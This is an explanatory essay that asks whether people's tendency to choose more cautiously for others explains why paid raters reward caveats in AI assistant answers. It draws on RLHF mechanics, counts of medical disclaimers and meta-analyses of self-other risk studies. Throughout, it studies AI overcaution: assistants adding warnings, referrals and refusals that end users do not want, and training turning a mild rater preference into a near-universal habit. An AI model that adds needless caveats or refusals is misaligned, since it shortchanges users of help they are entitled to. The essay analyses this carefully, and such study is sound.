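# Self-other differences in risk-taking as an explanation of why AI raters reward caution

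## The gap to be explained and the proposed explanation

Companies train AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini partly on the judgments of paid raters, who compare or score the assistants' answers. Critics say that raters reward warnings and refusals that end users, who ask questions for their own purposes, would rather do without. One proposed explanation comes from behavioural decision research, the study of how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. When people choose differently for someone else than for themselves in the same situation, researchers call the gap a self-other difference. In some experiments people take fewer risks for others than for themselves. Raters judge answers that strangers may act on, so they might reward a warning that they would skip if they had asked the question themselves.

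Suppose someone with a headache asks an assistant whether it is safe to take ibuprofen and paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) on the same day. One answer is yes for most adults, within the dose limits on each packet. A second answer is identical except for an added line advising people with kidney, liver or stomach problems to ask a pharmacist first. A rater picks the second answer, but the person with the headache would have picked the first. If this happens often, raters value added warnings more than end users do, and that difference needs an explanation.

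### Caveats, refusals and hedges

The extra line is a caveat, which is a warning, disclaimer or referral added to an answer that still does what the person asked. It takes the reader a few seconds to read. A refusal declines the request, so the reader doesn't get the answer. A hedge expresses uncertainty about the content, for instance by saying that the two drugs "probably" do not interact. It changes what the reader learns, and improves it if the uncertainty is real.

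Published definitions of refusal vary. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) counts only replies that decline a request on safety or ethical grounds. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, also counts replies that decline because the assistant lacks the ability or the information, and puts disclaimers that accompany an attempt at the task in a separate category.

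The data do not support treating all three as the same thing, as people who write about "overcautious" assistants often do. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, searched seven collections of human comparisons for features that predict which answer people picked, holding length constant. In one collection, HH-RLHF, which Anthropic gathered from paid raters, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected had a win rate (the share of comparisons an answer wins) 14 percentage points lower. Answers that went along with a violent or illegal request, where the alternative was to refuse, also had a win rate 14 points lower. The same pool of raters therefore disliked hedging but preferred refusals, so whether they appear to like caution depends on which of the two is used to measure it. Neither figure covers helpful answers that end with a warning.

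Evidence from end users has the same limit. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used chat logs to estimate whether people keep talking to an assistant after it refuses them. The study sorts first replies into refusals and everything else, so helpful answers with caveats fall in the comparison group. Even if such data showed a strong dislike of refusals, we couldn't infer from it how users feel about caveats.

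### From a rater's choice to an assistant's habit

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe how developers usually use comparisons between answers to change an assistant. Developers start with a language model that already imitates good answers. The model produces two or more answers to the same question, and a rater chooses the better one. The recorded choices are called preference data. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give answers numerical scores that predict the raters' choices. Finally, they adjust the assistant to produce answers with higher scores. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and fit the assistant to the comparisons directly.

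Lodoen and Orchard (2025) note in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the raters are typically crowdsourced workers. Companies also ask some end users to choose between two answers mid-conversation, so preference data can mix the two groups.

The fitting step usually uses the Bradley-Terry model. If the answer with the caveat has score r₁ and the plain answer has score r₀, the probability that a rater picks the answer with the caveat is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₀)). This probability depends only on the difference between the scores. If raters pick the answer with the caveat in 60% of comparisons, the fitted difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

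The last step can turn a mild preference into a near-universal habit. Developers maximise the score minus a penalty, of strength τ, for drifting away from the original model. The exact solution multiplies the original odds of the caveat against the plain answer by e^((r₁ − r₀)/τ). Suppose, with invented figures, that τ is 0.1 and that the original model adds the caveat 20% of the time when choosing between these two answers. A 60% preference among raters then multiplies the odds by about 58, and the caveat appears 94% of the time. If only 45% of raters had preferred the caveat, it would appear 3% of the time. Real training stops short of the exact solution, and a reward model also generalises from other questions, so these figures are not forecasts. They do show that an assistant can learn to add a warning nearly always even if its raters did not feel strongly about it.

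A reward model also has no access to the rater's reasons. Liu and colleagues illustrate preference data with a question about who is president of South Africa. The losing answer was "Jacob Zuma", and the winning one named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The rater may have wanted only the right name, but the data records the whole answer as the winner, including the hedge and the caveat.

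### How often assistants add medical caveats

Two counts of medical caveats from 2025 seem to contradict each other flatly.

Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, put 227 real patient queries to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025 and collected 908 answers. In 97% of them, the assistant advised the reader to consult a medical professional. Fewer than 1% had neither a referral nor any statement of the model's limits. GPT-4o did most of the grading, including that of its own answers, and its agreement with two doctors on a subset of 240 was moderate to substantial.

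The other count is the source of the widely reported collapse in medical disclaimers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models from five companies, three times each. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 generation, 12.4% from 2023, 7.5% from 2024 and 0.97% from 2025. (The journal *npj Digital Medicine* published the work later that year as *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*.)

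The two studies conflict mostly because they counted different things. Sharma and colleagues counted as disclaimers only statements that the model is not a medical professional, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and explicitly excluded advice to consult a physician. Reis graded answers on a five-step scale whose top three steps are all forms of such advice. An answer that ends "see your doctor if the pain gets worse" therefore counts as having no disclaimer in the first study and as a referral in the second.

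The questions also differ. Reis kept only queries from people with undiagnosed symptoms who had not yet seen a professional in person, and a referral is often the natural answer to such queries. But about a third of them described symptoms compatible with self-care or a delayed visit, and the typical reply to those from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 was an explicit recommendation to see a professional. If end users find any of the referrals unnecessary, it is probably those.

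The downward trend also needs care, because a change in the mix of models would move the yearly averages even if no company changed its practice. Sharma and colleagues collected every answer between February and April 2025, so the years refer to when the models came out. The 2022 figure is for GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. The 2024 average includes one Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, with disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 2.5%. However, the very low 2025 figures hold across the companies tested.

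A later count fits the explanation based on definitions. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in November 2025 and counted "please consult a professional doctor" as a disclaimer. They found disclaimers in 82.8% of 250 written answers about low back pain. The rate ranged from 36% for Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

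Definitions do not explain all of the variation, though. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays in cerebral palsy, counted only explicit statements that the model cannot give formal medical advice or diagnoses. That is close to the narrow definition, yet 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers included such a statement. Sharma and colleagues found rates as low as 1–2% for late-2024 OpenAI models on chest X-rays and skin images. The subject and the wording of the prompt evidently affect the rate a great deal.

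Assistants most likely have separate habits of giving disclaimers and making referrals. The "I am an AI, not a doctor" disclaimer has largely disappeared from answers to written medical questions, while referrals are still nearly standard when someone describes symptoms. This counts against the simple explanation that raters reward every kind of caveat, because training on their choices should then have preserved the disclaimer. Raters may care only about the referral, or developers may have removed the disclaimer themselves. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which design changes caused the decline, because companies do not publish how they govern these messages.

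The headline numbers are weaker evidence about the painkiller question than they appear. Sharma and colleagues included 100 questions on medication safety and drug interactions, and even GPT-3.5 Turbo attached its disclaimer to just 0.3% of those answers. But they did not count suggestions to ask a pharmacist, which is the caveat in the example. The two studies that did count referrals used questions about undiagnosed symptoms and back pain.

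### Four claims that can each fail

The proposed explanation joins four claims.

1. **Raters reward caveats.** Given two answers that differ only in a caveat, raters pick the one that has it more than half the time. The claim fails if caveats win only because they tend to come with longer or more accurate answers.
2. **End users reject them.** Given the same pair in reply to their own question, end users pick the plain answer. The claim fails if they like the caveat or barely notice it, and evidence that they dislike refusals cannot rescue it.
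3. **Raters treat rating as choosing for someone else.** They picture a reader who will bear the consequences and decide on that reader's behalf, which makes the rating a surrogate decision. The claim fails if they are doing something else, such as applying a rulebook.
4. **People choose more cautiously for others, or when they must answer for the choice.** The claim fails if the effect is absent on average, or if it is present for money gambles and missing for choices that resemble a warning about medicines.

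The gap exists only if both claims about what raters and end users prefer are true. If they are true but one of the other claims is false, the gap has some other cause.

The claim about how raters see their task gets the least attention and may be the weakest. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters faced with routine factual content often produce ratings just to satisfy the demands of the task, and that when answers have mixed strengths, they judge by whichever dimension stands out. If two answers are identical up to the last line, that line stands out, and a rater could mark the longer answer as more thorough without considering the risk to anyone's kidneys. Instructions could also lead raters to the same choice. Lodoen and Orchard list "harmless" among the standard criteria that inform raters' judgments, and it includes taking care with guidance on sensitive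 topics. A rater who follows that criterion may reward the caveat because the employer asked for it.

The claim about caution contains two distinct mechanisms. One is concern for the person who bears the outcome. The other is accountability, which is the expectation that one may have to justify a choice to someone who can reward or punish it. A rater whose supervisor checks their work could prefer a response with a caveat purely to protect themselves.

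### When a caveat is worth reading

A little arithmetic shows how the claims fit together and how large the effects would have to be. Let p be the chance that a caveat prevents a harm, L the loss if that harm occurs, and c the cost of reading the caveat, in the same units as L. A reader wants the caveat if

p × L > c.

All the numbers here and below are invented. If p = 0.001, L = 500 and c = 1, the expected benefit of the caveat is 0.5, which is less than the reading cost of 1, so the end user rejects it. A rater judging the same caveat on the user's behalf weights the user's loss at 1.3 and counts the reading cost as only 0.6, because someone else will do the reading. The benefit becomes 0.65, which exceeds 0.6, so the rater accepts the caveat.

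Neither adjustment would have been enough alone. With only the extra weight on the loss, the expected loss counts as 0.65 against a reading cost of 1. With only the discounted reading cost, the figures are 0.5 and 0.6. Let w be the weight on the other person's loss and k the fraction of the reading cost that the rater counts. The rater then favors a caveat when w × p × L > k × c, or equivalently when p × L / c exceeds k / w. In the example k / w is about 0.46, while the user's own threshold is 1, so rater and user disagree only about caveats whose ratio falls between those two values. Both want a warning about taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner, and neither needs a reminder to swallow tablets with water. The explanation therefore predicts a gap only for warnings with intermediate ratios, which is a more specific claim than the general complaint that assistants are overcautious.

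Only w represents a self-other difference in how people weigh risk. The discount k reflects the fact that the rater does not have to live with an assistant that repeats the same warning every week. With w = 1, any k below 0.5 gives the same verdict, so the psychology of choosing for others would not be needed to explain it. Accountability needs its own term, a, for the penalty the rater expects for passing over the caveat, which makes the rule w × p × L + a > k × c. With w and k both at 1, an a above 0.5 is enough to give that verdict. If nobody checks the ratings, a should fall to zero while w stays the same.

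A further difficulty is that the person asking usually knows more about the chance p than the rater does. Suppose that 95% of the people who ask about the two painkillers are healthy, with p = 0.001, and 5% have kidney disease, with p = 0.03. The average p is 0.00245, which multiplied by 500 gives about 1.2. A rater with no extra concern for others, no discount on reading and no supervisor would accept the caveat, but the 95% who are healthy would be right to reject it. This rater is no more cautious for strangers than for themselves, but knows less about who is asking. To measure w, an experimenter has to give people who choose for others the same facts those others have.

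## What studies of choosing for others have found

Economists and psychologists have run experiments that meet this condition since the late 1960s. In the usual design, an experimenter describes a safe option and a risky one, asks people to choose for themselves and for someone else, and compares how often they take the risk in each case.

*I Choose For You* (Agranov, Echenique and Saito, 2026) describes two experiments with opposite results. Reynolds and colleagues found in 2009 that people picked a risky option for themselves more often than for a group of others. Chakravarty and colleagues reported in 2011 that management students in India took more risk with other people's money than with their own. Someone explaining why raters like caveats could cite only the 2009 experiment, so it makes sense to start with reviews that pool many studies.

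### Opposite effects that average to zero

Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, pooled 78 effect sizes from 49 studies with 7,576 participants (the methods text gives 72 effect sizes, but the paper's counts by domain add up to 78). Each effect size is a g, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive g means people took more risk for someone else than for themselves, and a negative g means they took less. If raters are more cautious for strangers than for themselves, their g is negative.

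Two of the three researchers independently coded every study and agreed 89% of the time. They sorted the choices into three domains. Of the 78 effects, 54 came from financial choices, mostly gambles and investments for small sums. Another 15 came from medical choices, such as whether to accept a treatment or a vaccine, and nine came from interpersonal choices, such as whether to ask someone out.

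Over all the studies, g was 0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.092 to 0.109. Taken alone, that number would sink the claim that people choose more cautiously for others. The domains, however, look nothing like the average:

| Domain | Studies | g | 95% interval | g after correction for missing studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 31 | 0.036 | −0.095 to 0.167 | −0.011 |
| Medical | 11 | −0.297 | −0.481 to −0.112 | −0.194 |
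| Interpersonal | 8 | 0.571 | 0.296 to 0.847 | 0.657 |
| All | 49 | 0.009 | −0.092 to 0.109 | −0.089 |

(A second calculation, which lets one study contribute several effects, gives −0.267 for medical choices, 0.554 for interpersonal ones and 0.010 for financial ones.)

The overall figure is almost exactly what the three domains produce when they cancel out. A meta-analysis gives more weight to more precise estimates. Judging by the widths of the intervals, the financial average deserves about 58% of the weight, the medical average 29% and the interpersonal average 13%. The sum is then

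0.58 × 0.036 + 0.29 × (−0.297) + 0.13 × 0.571 ≈ 0.009.

The review's average of zero depends on which experiments researchers happened to run. If they had studied more medical decisions and fewer romantic ones, the same method would have produced a negative average, and people would now cite the review as proof that we are more cautious when choosing for others.

Psychologists call a g of −0.30 a small effect. If half of a group would take the risky option for themselves, the usual conversion between odds and effect sizes implies that about 37% would take it for someone else and 63% would choose the safe one. If the effect carried over in full to the rating of answers, raters would choose a caveat in about 63% of comparisons when half of end users would choose it. Training can turn a preference of that size into something a model does almost every time, so a small effect would be enough for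 the explanation to work.

### Missing studies

The last column of the table concerns publication bias. Journals are more likely to publish striking results, so a pool of studies can exaggerate an effect if it leaves out unpublished ones. Batteux and colleagues also searched for unpublished work, which supplied 27 of their 78 effects, and these effects did not differ significantly from the rest. They then looked for signs of missing studies.

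Effects found in small studies vary more widely around the true effect than those found in large studies, so a plot of effects against their precision should look like a symmetrical funnel. A gap on one side suggests that some results were never published. The trim-and-fill method estimates how many studies are missing, adds mirror images of studies on the fuller side, and recalculates the average. Egger's test checks whether small studies report systematically different effects from large ones.

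Trim-and-fill added ten studies on the cautious side of the overall plot, which moved the average to −0.089, still not clearly different from zero. In the medical domain it added four studies on the risk-taking side, which shrank the effect by a third, to −0.19. Egger's test found no significant asymmetry in either case, and Batteux and colleagues concluded that bias had probably not affected these results. That seems fair for the overall result, but the explanation of caveats depends on the medical effect, for which −0.19 may be the safer figure. Using it lowers the 63% in the example to 59%.

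The interpersonal effect is the largest in the review, but it is based on the narrowest evidence. All the studies of it used or adapted the same set of scenarios about relationships, so their close agreement may partly reflect the scenarios.

### Gains and losses

People also choose differently when the same amounts are losses instead of gains, which researchers call a difference in frame. Most people prefer a sure €50 to a coin toss for €100, but many would rather risk losing €100 on a coin toss than accept a sure loss of €50.

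The near-zero result for financial decisions also combines two opposite effects. People took slightly more risk for others than for themselves when only gains were at stake (g = 0.163, just short of significance) and less when only losses were (g = −0.264, interval −0.507 to −0.022). There was almost no difference for gambles that could end in either a gain or a loss (g = −0.020).

Batteux and colleagues report the same figure, −0.264, for pure losses across all domains, because all 12 of those effects were financial. The seven effects for a loss with some chance of a gain (g = −0.300) were all medical, typically involving a treatment that might cure an illness. The review therefore can't fully separate the effect of a decision's subject from that of its frame. People may be careful with others in medicine because health is at stake, or because the scenario begins with someone ill.

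The medical studies with a gain frame could help to tell these apart, but they provide only six effects, with an average of −0.203 and an interval that includes zero. Batteux and colleagues read this as caution that appears with losses and not with gains. But the two medical averages are close (−0.203 for gains and −0.300 for losses), and the test they report (Q = 8.39) matches a test of whether both averages are zero, not whether they differ. It is at least as plausible that people are a little more careful with someone else's health in either frame.

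### How close the review comes to a rater's task

Paid raters judge answers for strangers, but only four of the 15 medical effects concerned a stranger. The other 11 concerned someone close to the chooser, such as a relative, a friend or a long-term patient. Batteux and colleagues conclude that people take less medical risk for those close to them than for strangers, but their averages show slightly more caution for strangers (−0.319) than for close others (−0.260). The figure for strangers is not statistically significant because four effects leave a very wide interval, from −0.776 to 0.138, so caution about a stranger's health has barely been tested.

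A more basic mismatch is that Batteux and colleagues included only choices and excluded ratings and advice, whereas a rater's job is to rate, and a caveat is itself advice. They also restricted the review to recipients who have no say and must accept the outcome, but someone who reads a line about kidney disease still decides whether to take the tablets. The rater controls only what the reader is told, which is much less control than a doctor or an investor has in these studies, and it may prompt less concern or a different kind of concern.

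Batteux and colleagues also could not separate concern for the other person from fear of blame. They expected accountability to make people more careful, but too few studies had varied it to test whether it changed the size of the effect. In the rule for when a rater accepts a caveat, w is the extra weight on another person's loss and a is the penalty for failing to play safe. The review's averages combine the two, so the medical effect (g = −0.30) could come from either.

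Every medical choice in the review was hypothetical. In the financial studies, whether anyone received real money made no detectable difference. That is mildly reassuring, but it may not hold for medical choices, because people have little to gain from looking prudent about a €3 gamble and may want to look responsible when choosing for an imaginary patient.

### Two other meta-analyses

An earlier review by Pavel Atanasov found instead that people were more cautious overall when choosing for others (d = 0.15, where d is the same kind of measure as g and a positive value here means *more* caution). Its abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), covers 28 effects from 18 studies with 4,784 participants. The effect came entirely from choices with possible losses, where d was 0.33. For choices with only gains, d was −0.06. Batteux and colleagues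 note that Atanasov used only studies from before 2012 and so missed much of the literature.

Atanasov's review found that people chose more cautiously for others than for themselves when the chooser and recipient had a reciprocal relationship (d = 0.33). The effect was weak and not significant when they had no such relationship (d = 0.11). This is relevant to raters because the effect may be smallest among strangers, but the evidence is only suggestive, since the difference between the two results was not significant.

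*Decision making for others involving risk* (Polman and Wu, 2020) covers the larger literature up to 2020. *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) gives that paper's average effect as d = 0.10, and its effects in high-stakes hypothetical scenarios as −0.66 to −0.78. Mayiwar does not state which sign means less risk for others. If negative values do, as in Batteux and colleagues' review, then Polman and Wu found that people took slightly more risk for others on average, but much less in the high-stakes scenarios.

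The two reviews hardly disagree on the average effect. A value of 0.10 lies just inside Batteux and colleagues' interval, and both reviews found that the effect varies widely between kinds of decision. They differ on the size of the caution when something serious is at stake. Polman and Wu's figure of −0.7 is more than twice the medical effect of −0.30, though a high-stakes scenario need not be medical. An explanation of rater behaviour would look much stronger if it used −0.7 rather than −0.3 or −0.19, but later experiments give little reason to choose the larger effect.

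### Experiments since the reviews

Mayiwar ran four preregistered experiments (with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance) to look for the large effect in people who make decisions for others as part of their work. The 1,337 participants, all in Norway, were financial advisers at a trade union, leaders in a municipality, leaders at a hospital, and a general sample of employees. Each person read one scenario, about a pension, layoffs or a salary negotiation, and rated their preference between a safe and a risky plan on a nine-point scale, either for themselves or for a client or colleague. Everyone saw the scenario once as a gain and once as a loss.

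The advisers averaged 3.45 for themselves and 3.19 for a client, where a higher score means more appetite for risk. In the other three experiments, the averages for self and other were within 0.05 of each other. None of the four differences was significant. The first three experiments each had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of just under 0.4 standard deviations, and the fourth could detect one of 0.25. The experiments would very probably have detected an effect of −0.7 but could easily have missed one of −0.1.

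The one exception was that the financial advisers made safer choices for clients when Mayiwar looked only at which plan people chose and ignored how strongly they preferred it. Mayiwar had not planned this as the main analysis, so the result deserves limited trust. But the advisers were also the only group who chose for a client rather than a colleague, and Mayiwar suggests that their training in careful, objective advice may explain the result. A rater's caution could likewise come from the employer's instructions rather than from any general human tendency.

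Agranov and colleagues suspected a problem with the standard design. When a choice for a stranger costs nothing, a participant who doesn't care about the stranger still has to pick something, and the experimenter records it as a preference. Their remedy puts the participant's own money at stake, in three steps:

1. They find a sure sum and a gamble that the participant values equally when the money is their own.
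2. They find how much of their own money the participant would forgo so that a stranger receives the sure sum.
3. They find how much the participant would forgo so that the stranger receives the gamble.

A fixed exchange rate scales the amounts for the stranger. A person may find a sure sum and a gamble equally good when the money is their own. If they would pay $2 for the stranger to have the sure sum but only $1.50 for the stranger to have the gamble, they are more risk-averse for the stranger than for themselves. Someone who would pay nothing for either is selfish, and the standard design tends not to reveal this.

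The most common pattern in this experiment was to be more cautious for the stranger than for oneself. Agranov and colleagues also ran a costless version, which understated how many people were more cautious for others and how many were equally cautious for both. They trusted the costly version more because its results were more consistent across tasks and better predicted answers held back from the analysis.

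This is the best recent support for the claim that people are more careful with strangers' money, but its use here is limited in two ways. First, the most common pattern may not describe most people, and it can't be compared with an average such as g. Second, raters choose at no cost to themselves, since picking the longer answer doesn't reduce their pay. The design that Agranov and colleagues criticise may therefore be a better model for predicting what raters do, even if it is a poor way to measure what people want for each other.

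Other experiments have produced less clear results. *Risk taking on behalf of others* (2020) reports a weak tendency to take less risk with other people's money, but a large majority of participants switched between taking more, less and the same risk as they took with their own. This suggests that being careful on behalf of others is not a stable trait. *Decision makers use social information to update their preferences* reports that people chose for others just as they did for themselves.

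Olschewski, Dietsch and Ludvig (2019), in *Anti-social motives explain increased risk aversion for others in decisions from experience*, ran two preregistered experiments in which people learned the odds by sampling outcomes instead of reading them. Participants were more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves, but only when the risky option had the higher expected value, so playing safe cost the other person money on average. The researchers attribute this to anti-social motives, the opposite of concern for the other person. A choice can look protective and still be bad for the person it is meant to protect, and end users make the same complaint about needless warnings.

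Neither Mayiwar nor Agranov and colleagues tested decisions about health. The new null results weaken the idea that people are generally cautious when choosing for others, but the evidence for the medical effect is about as strong as it was in 2019.

### Why people might choose differently for others

According to *social values theory*, people weigh many considerations when they choose for themselves, but go by what society approves of when they choose for someone else. The theory predicts that people will take more risk for a friend than for themselves where people admire boldness, and less where they admire prudence. In *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, Stone, Choi and colleagues tested the prediction about prudence with scenarios about physical safety.

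This theory fits the differences between domains best. Plausibly, we admire a friend who asks someone out and blame anyone who gambles with a patient's health. Small sums of money carry no obvious norm, and the average self-other difference for them is about zero. However, Stone and Allgaier, who proposed the theory in 2008, had helped write the relationship scenarios that every interpersonal study used, so those results are not an independent test. Batteux and colleagues also acknowledge that the social values in a given situation are hard to establish. Unless researchers measure approval separately, they can explain any result after the fact by saying that society must value it.

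The theory predicts that raters should reward a warning in an answer about painkillers, but might well penalise one in an answer about whether to text an ex. If raters simply had a general taste for caution, they would tend to reward both.

The *risk-as-feelings* hypothesis holds that dread and hope keep people from choosing purely by the odds when they choose for themselves, and that these feelings are weaker when someone else will bear the outcome. Choices for others should therefore be closer to risk-neutral, meaning based only on expected value. Because people tend to avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses, the hypothesis predicts that they will take more risk for others with gains and less with losses, which is the pattern in the financial studies. Losecaat Vermeer, Boksem and Sanfey, in *Third-party decision-making under risk as a function of prior gains and losses*, found something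 similar with 115 students who had just won or lost €1.20 on an unrelated task. The students were more willing to gamble after a loss than after a win, but the difference was smaller when they were playing for someone else.

Other evidence supports the hypothesis less well. If weaker feelings reduce the fear of losing, people should accept more gambles for others when a loss is possible, and *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion* (2016) reports that they do. But Batteux and colleagues' 18 financial effects of this kind average −0.020, and in Atanasov's review possible losses were associated with more caution for others. In Mayiwar's experiments, the frame influenced choices for others about as much as choices for oneself. The hypothesis predicts a weaker effect for others, but the experiments had too few participants to detect a modest weakening, so they count against only a strong version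 of the hypothesis. The medical gain-frame average of −0.203 also has the opposite sign to the one the hypothesis predicts, though the interval is wide.

Risk-as-feelings probably predicts the opposite of what the proposed explanation needs when it is applied to caveats. People prefer risk when they face losses of moderate probability, but they usually become too careful when a loss is very unlikely, which is why they buy insurance against rare disasters. A harm that one reader in a thousand suffers is very unlikely. If a rater feels less dread about it than the reader does, then w is below 1, and the rater should want fewer warnings than the reader.

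*Psychological distance* is how far away a person or event seems. The greater the distance, the more abstractly we think about the person or event, and the less the emotional details move us. This idea predicts larger self-other differences for strangers than for friends. Batteux and colleagues found no such pattern across all their studies, and the two medical averages are too close and too uncertain to show one. The financial studies showed a slight trend toward more risk for strangers and less for friends and groups. Atanasov also found a hint of more caution for people one has a relationship with. If distance has any effect, it seems to make people less protective, and raters are very distant from the unknown people typing questions.

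Two further accounts are based on fear of blame, but they make opposite predictions about losses. Atanasov suggests that people who choose for others care more about avoiding blame for a loss than about earning credit for a gain, which should make them cautious whenever a loss is possible. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* predicts instead that people will avoid a *sure* loss on someone else's behalf, because it would plainly be their doing. They should then gamble more for others over losses and less over gains. The financial averages in Batteux and colleagues' review go against both of that paper's predictions, with more risk-taking for others over gains (0.163) and less over losses (−0.264).

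## Choosing and advising when health or physical safety is at stake

A warning about painkillers is more like a choice about physical safety than a €3 gamble, so experiments on safety and medicine are the best guide to how raters might treat a caveat. They also include the fairest test of social values theory, because the researchers measured what people approve of before measuring choices.

### Careful for a friend

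Stone and colleagues first gave 309 undergraduates 31 short dilemmas, each with a risky and a safe option. The students said which option they would take, which their "ideal self" would take, and how much their social circle would approve of each. In dilemmas about physical safety, the students said they would take the risk 43.2% of the time, but that their ideal selves would take it only 29.8% of the time. The pattern reversed in romantic dilemmas, where they would take the risk 33.9% of the time and their ideal selves 63.1%. The approval ratings showed the same pattern as the ideal-self choices. The researchers then kept eight safety dilemmas in which both measures clearly favoured caution and four romantic ones in which both favoured risk.

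Another 270 students went through these twelve dilemmas. A group of 91 chose for themselves. A further 91 wrote down the name of a same-sex friend with similar values, imagined that the friend had asked them to decide, and chose for the friend. The other 88 also named a friend, but predicted what the friend would do. The table shows how often each group picked the risky option:

| Dilemmas | Chose for oneself | Chose for a friend | Predicted a friend's choice |
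|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety | 30.5% | 18.0% | 32.4% |
| Romance | 54.9% | 77.2% | 53.1% |

A general preference for caution on other people's behalf can't explain both rows. The students predicted that their friends would choose almost as they did themselves, so they didn't think their friends were more careful about safety or bolder in love. Their choices for a friend differed from what they expected the friend to choose. Social values theory predicts all of this. It also predicts larger gaps where approval is stronger, and Stone and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between the two across the dilemmas, after controlling for the two types. That figure is unreliable because it rests on only twelve hand-picked dilemmas.

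The gap varied a lot between the safety dilemmas. About 49% of students would keep their own seat beside a passenger with flu, but only 16% would choose that for a friend. Without that dilemma, the average gap falls from 12.5 percentage points to 9.6. The gap for a broken smoke detector was 5.5 points, which could easily be chance. The three dilemmas about pills (caffeine pills, diet pills and a Ritalin-like drug) are the most like the painkiller question. On average, 34% of students would take the pills themselves and 23% would choose them for a friend.

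In most of the other safety dilemmas, the safe option involves some hassle, such as badgering a landlord or sending back a wobbly shelf, and someone choosing for a friend doesn't have to deal with it. The results could therefore reflect either a larger w (the weight on the other person's loss) or a smaller k (the fraction of the other person's burden that the chooser counts). A student might choose to send back a friend's shelf because they worry more about the friend's injuries, or because they barely count the friend's trip to the post office.

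A follow-up with 312 students used three public health scenarios: wearing masks in a bird flu outbreak, staying away from home after a radioactive bomb, and washing hands in flu season. Each one set out safety information and the drawbacks of acting on it. Half of the students decided what they and then a friend should do, and half predicted what they and the friend would do. In every scenario, students decided on more caution for the friend than for themselves but predicted that the friend would be less careful than they were. (Not every one of these differences was significant on its own.)

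Stone and colleagues suggest that people like to think they are more sensible than average. If raters think they are more sensible than the people who ask questions, they would put the chance of harm higher for those people than for themselves. This would give them a reason to favour a reminder even with no extra concern for strangers.

All these choices were hypothetical and concerned a close friend. The researchers selected the first set of safety dilemmas because people approve of caution in them, and make no claim about safety decisions in general. If the theory is right, raters should reward a warning that people approve of, even when the risk is small.

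### What doctors choose and recommend for patients

Doctors make health decisions for other people every day, usually for people who are not their friends. In *On defensive decision making*, Garcia-Retamero and Galesic (2012) gave 80 general practitioners in Spain and 80 of their patients questionnaires about choosing between a risky treatment and a conservative one. All the doctors and patients chose for themselves. Some of the doctors also chose for their patients, and others predicted what their patients would choose.

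The doctors picked much more conservative treatments for patients than for themselves, even when they correctly predicted that the patients would want the riskier treatment. Most of the doctors cited fear of legal consequences.

Stone and colleagues describe a related study by the same two researchers, who asked doctors about the last patient they had seen and the next one they would see. The doctors predicted their last patients' choices quite accurately but overestimated how bold their next patients would be. Even so, they chose cautiously for the next patients. Raters never meet the person who asked the question, so they are in the position of a doctor thinking about the next patient.

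However, students who later answered the same scenarios took more risk for a classmate than for themselves. This may be partly because the illness was not very severe. Still, doctors did the opposite in the same scenarios, so the result seems to depend on being a doctor as well as on the subject being medical.

Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011) sent American doctors one of two hypothetical cases and randomly assigned them to imagine being the patient or to advise one. One case, described in American Medical News (2011), offered two operations for colon cancer. Both cured 80% of patients without complications. With the first, the remaining 20% died within two years. With the second, 16% died and 4% survived with complications such as chronic diarrhoea. Of the 242 doctors who received this case, 37.8% of those choosing for themselves chose the operation with more deaths, and 24.5% of those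 advising a patient recommended it.

The other case was a new avian flu that killed 10% of the people it infected. According to Sleep Review's *Making a recommendation changes how doctors think about medical choices*, a treatment would halve deaths from the flu but would itself kill 1% of patients and paralyse 4%, so the overall death rate would fall from 10% to 6%. Among the 698 doctors who received this case, 62.9% would have declined the treatment for themselves, while 48.5% recommended that a patient decline it. The researchers chose unfamiliar cases so that doctors could not rely on habit.

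The "cautious" option here is the one with fewer deaths but unpleasant side effects. In both cases, four in every hundred patients who would otherwise die survive with complications or paralysis. Anyone who would rather live that way than die should choose it. Ubel, speaking to Medical Xpress (2011), therefore considered the doctors' advice better than their own choices. He argued that fear of side effects leads doctors to choose badly for themselves, and that giving advice "may reset the balance between emotion and reason".

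If Ubel is right, the people choosing for themselves made the mistake. Stone and colleagues make a similar point about their romantic dilemmas, in which students often did not ask someone to dance even though their ideal selves would have. An end user's dislike of a caveat is therefore weak evidence that the caveat is useless. It may only show that the user, like the doctors, gives too much weight to a small, immediate drawback.

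Ubel's explanation does not easily fit the safety dilemmas, though. If people feel less dread on a friend's behalf, they should be more willing to let the friend keep an unstable shelf, but the students were less willing. The two findings are consistent only if people deciding for a friend feel less about the milder drawback, such as diarrhoea or the bother of returning a shelf, but still give the worse outcome its full weight. This would mean that k is below 1 and w is unchanged.

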